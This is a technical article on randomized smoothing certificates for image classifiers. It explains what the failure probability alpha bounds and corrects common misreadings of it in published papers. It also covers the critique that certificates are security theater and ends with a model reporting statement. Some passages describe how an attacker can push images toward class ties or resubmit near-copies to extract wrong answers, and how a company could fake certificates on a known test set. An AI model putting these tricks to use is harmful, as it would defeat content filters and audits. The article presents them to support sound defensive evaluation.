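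For most inputs, the failure probability is far below this limit. Suppose f returns the right class on 60% of noisy copies and one other class on the remaining 40%. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, the wrong class needs 553 votes to be certified, but its expected count is only 400. The probability of that happening is below 10⁻²⁰, so an attacker who repeated the query for years would almost certainly fail.

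However, an attacker who can alter the image can push it towards a tie while staying inside the certified radius, as in the forced abstentions described earlier. Near a tie between two classes, PREDICT returns the wrong one with probability up to 0.0005. The chance of at least one wrong answer can then reach 39% in 1,000 tries and over 99% in 10,000. The certificate still holds because it covers g, not the output of PREDICT. These errors matter when an attacker needs only one success, for example to get a banned picture past a filter.

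A system can also raise its error rate far above α by rerunning PREDICT after each abstention until it gets a class. When two classes are almost exactly tied, almost every run abstains, and the rare answers are split about evenly between the two. The final answer is then wrong about half the time, even though at α = 0.001 each run has at most a 0.001 probability of returning the wrong class.

The remedy is to limit the number of runs per input and divide the permitted failure probability among them. If α is one in a million, the probability that at least one of 1,000 runs returns an answer different from g's is at most 0.1%. The limit must also cover near-copies, because an attacker can change one pixel by one step and resubmit the image. Certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a clear margin, also helps because the attacker can then no longer reach a tie.

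### The clean input and the input received

The certificates in a published test are centred on clean images. A deployed system has only the image it received, so any certificate it computes is centred on that image, which somebody may already have altered.

Such a certificate is still useful if one can assume that attackers are limited to perturbations shorter than some r. If the system acts on an answer only when the radius at the received image is at least r, a true certificate also covers the clean image, as in the earlier comparison with the proxy. The system can then act on a wrong answer only if the certificate is false or g was already wrong on the clean image:

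P(wrong answer acted on) ≤ P(g is wrong on the clean input) + α.

For the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5, this bound is about 43% for any r. The earlier bound, for a system that acts on every answer from PREDICT, was 54% at r = 0.5.

The drawback is that the system hands over more decisions, because an attack of length d can shorten the radius at the received image by up to d. If an attacker moves an image with a radius of 0.64 by 0.3, the radius is still at least 0.34, which is enough to cover the distance back to the clean image. If the attacker moves it by 0.4, the radius may be only 0.24, which is too short to cover that distance. The system then can't rule out that g's answer has changed, even though it hasn't.

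An image attacked by a perturbation of length up to r is sure to get a certificate at radius r only if the clean image has a certified radius of about 2r. For r = 0.5, the relevant accuracy for this classifier is therefore the 37% it achieved at radius 1, not the 46% at radius 0.5. The certified accuracy reported in a paper is higher than the share of certificates to expect in use, under attack.

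These certificates do not detect attacks. Attacked images may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to a boundary between classes, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. An unaltered but ambiguous photograph can also have a small radius.

### Misreadings and corrected statements

The table sets three common misreadings of α = 0.001 beside statements that the proofs support.

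| Misreading | Corrected statement |
|---|---|
| "99.9% of inputs are safe." | At each input, CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most 0.1%. The share of inputs on which g is correct and robust is a separate quantity, about 49% for ImageNet at radius 0.5. |
| "This certificate is 99.9% likely to be true." | Before the noise draw, the chance that CERTIFY would return a false certificate for this input was at most 0.1%. |
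| "One failure per thousand uses." | On average, at most one run of PREDICT in a thousand returns a class other than g's. Errors made by g come on top of that. |

Common shorthand encourages people to attach the 99.9% to a finished certificate. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020), which extends smoothing to data such as graphs, states that the certificate "holds with probability 1−α". *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses "confidence level", which is better but only helps readers who know that a confidence level describes the procedure and not a single result.

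An appendix by Cohen and colleagues describes α as an upper bound on the probability "that any example's certification is inaccurate". This is correct if "any" means "each", but not if it means "at least one", because the chance of at least one false certificate among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images they certified could be close to 100%.

Fischer and colleagues make three slips in their segmentation paper. The first is the sentence saying that PREDICT abstains with probability at most α. They also write that if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − α. This is the misreading of Proposition 2 described earlier, with the condition moved outside the probability. Later they describe partial results that hold "with probability α" where they mean 1 − α. These are slips of wording, not errors of proof. The paper prints both procedures correctly, applies the union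 bound correctly just before the third slip, and defines the error that SegCertify controls as returning a class when the model should abstain.

Schuchardt and Günnemann state in an appendix that they set α to 0.01, so that each certificate holds with probability 99.9%, but an α of 0.01 corresponds to 99%. Their main text and another appendix both give α = 0.001, so the 0.01 is almost certainly a typo. Using it to reproduce the results would change them slightly. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the largest radius is 3.20σ at α = 0.001 and 3.31σ at α = 0.01.

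The pseudocode in Seferis and colleagues uses the same votes to pick the leading class and to compute the lower bound on that class's probability. This can almost double the failure probability near a tie, so the stated confidence is no longer exactly right. The effect on a reported accuracy would be negligible.

### Whether certificates promise too much

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified defences may provide "more security theater than actual security". Words such as "certified" and "guarantee" suggest protection against attacks in general, but a certificate covers only one kind of perturbation up to a certain size, and attacked images can receive certificates too. An organisation that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other security measures. Cullen and colleagues compare this to differential privacy, where companies can use a formal guarantee as advertising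 that gives users only the appearance of a benefit.

The paper also considers two objections to its position. The first is that even an incomplete improvement in robustness is still an improvement. The paper accepts this but predicts that the false sense of security will outweigh the benefit. The second is that researchers write for technical readers and aren't responsible for how others understand them. The paper answers that people without technical training will eventually rely on these systems and may overestimate them if nobody explains the limits.

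Defenders of smoothing can reply that the pointwise claim is true as stated, since it is about whether the answer is stable, not whether it is correct. Rosenfeld, a co-author of the 2019 paper, made this distinction five years before the criticism appeared, writing of a certified classifier that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". The example there is a loan or parole decision. The person affected may care less about the system's average accuracy than about whether somebody manipulated this particular decision, and a certificate can address that concern.

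These positions are compatible because one concerns what a theorem proves and the other concerns what people think it proves. Cullen and colleagues offer examples and arguments about perception but no study of users, and they call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects expectations. They probably go too far in suggesting that only the absence of a certificate currently gives reliable information. They acknowledge that the class stays constant if attackers are limited to perturbations within the certified size, which is worth knowing for a loan decision. But the worry about misreading is reasonable, since it is easy to misstate what α applies to, and even specialists do so in their papers.

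Voráček and Hein expected in 2022 that agencies enforcing the EU's AI Act would evaluate certified robustness, and they described how a dishonest company could cheat. The company would combine an ordinary network with a classifier that exploits rounding errors to obtain false certificates near the images of a known test set. The combined system would show excellent certified accuracy at a large radius on those images, with the usual α = 0.001, but behave like the ordinary network everywhere else. They compare this to the car manufacturers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests. Their repaired procedure prevents this trick, and testing on fresh images the company has never seen would prevent others like it.

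Cullen and colleagues describe two frameworks for managing such risks, the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as calling for continuous monitoring. But they suggest that for a small organisation, keeping a record of certificates may be enough to satisfy an auditor. Such a record would not contain a failure rate, which the organisation has to measure by checking a random sample of its system's answers. If 29% of answers are wrong, checking 1,000 of them estimates the rate to within about 3 percentage points and requires no noise samples beyond those the system already used.

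### A model reporting statement

A report on a smoothed classifier should give the radius, the value of α, the number of noisy copies, the number and source of the inputs, and the number of abstentions, so that readers can work out both terms of the bound. It should also give results for the procedure that will run in use, which is often PREDICT rather than CERTIFY. The numbers in the following example are invented but consistent with one another. The 48.5% comes from applying Theorem 6 with ρ = 0.001, then subtracting a margin for the random choice of photographs.

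> The value α = 0.001 limits errors from noise sampling on each run, not the rate of wrong answers. We tested the classifier on 5,000 photographs, drawn at random from all those that the cameras at our three sites took between March and May 2026. Two people labelled each photograph. We ran CERTIFY once on each photograph with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, using 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 100,000 fresh ones to compute the radius, measured as Euclidean length with pixel values from 0 to 1. It returned the correct class with a radius of at least 0.5 for 2,500 photographs (50%), the correct class with a smaller radius for 850 (17%) and a wrong class for 1,150 (23%), and it abstained on 500 (10%). We conclude with 95% confidence that the smoothed classifier is correct and robust at radius 0.5 on at least 48.5% of photographs from this source. If an attacker altered every photograph by less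 than 0.5, up to 51.6% of requests could get a wrong answer. In use, the system runs PREDICT once per request, with 1,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. On the same photographs, without an attack, it was correct on 3,450 (69%), wrong on 1,300 (26%) and abstained on 250 (5%). An attacker may be able to force more abstentions, all of which a person reviews. These results do not cover larger perturbations, rotations, other cameras, other seasons or repeated attempts with the same photograph.
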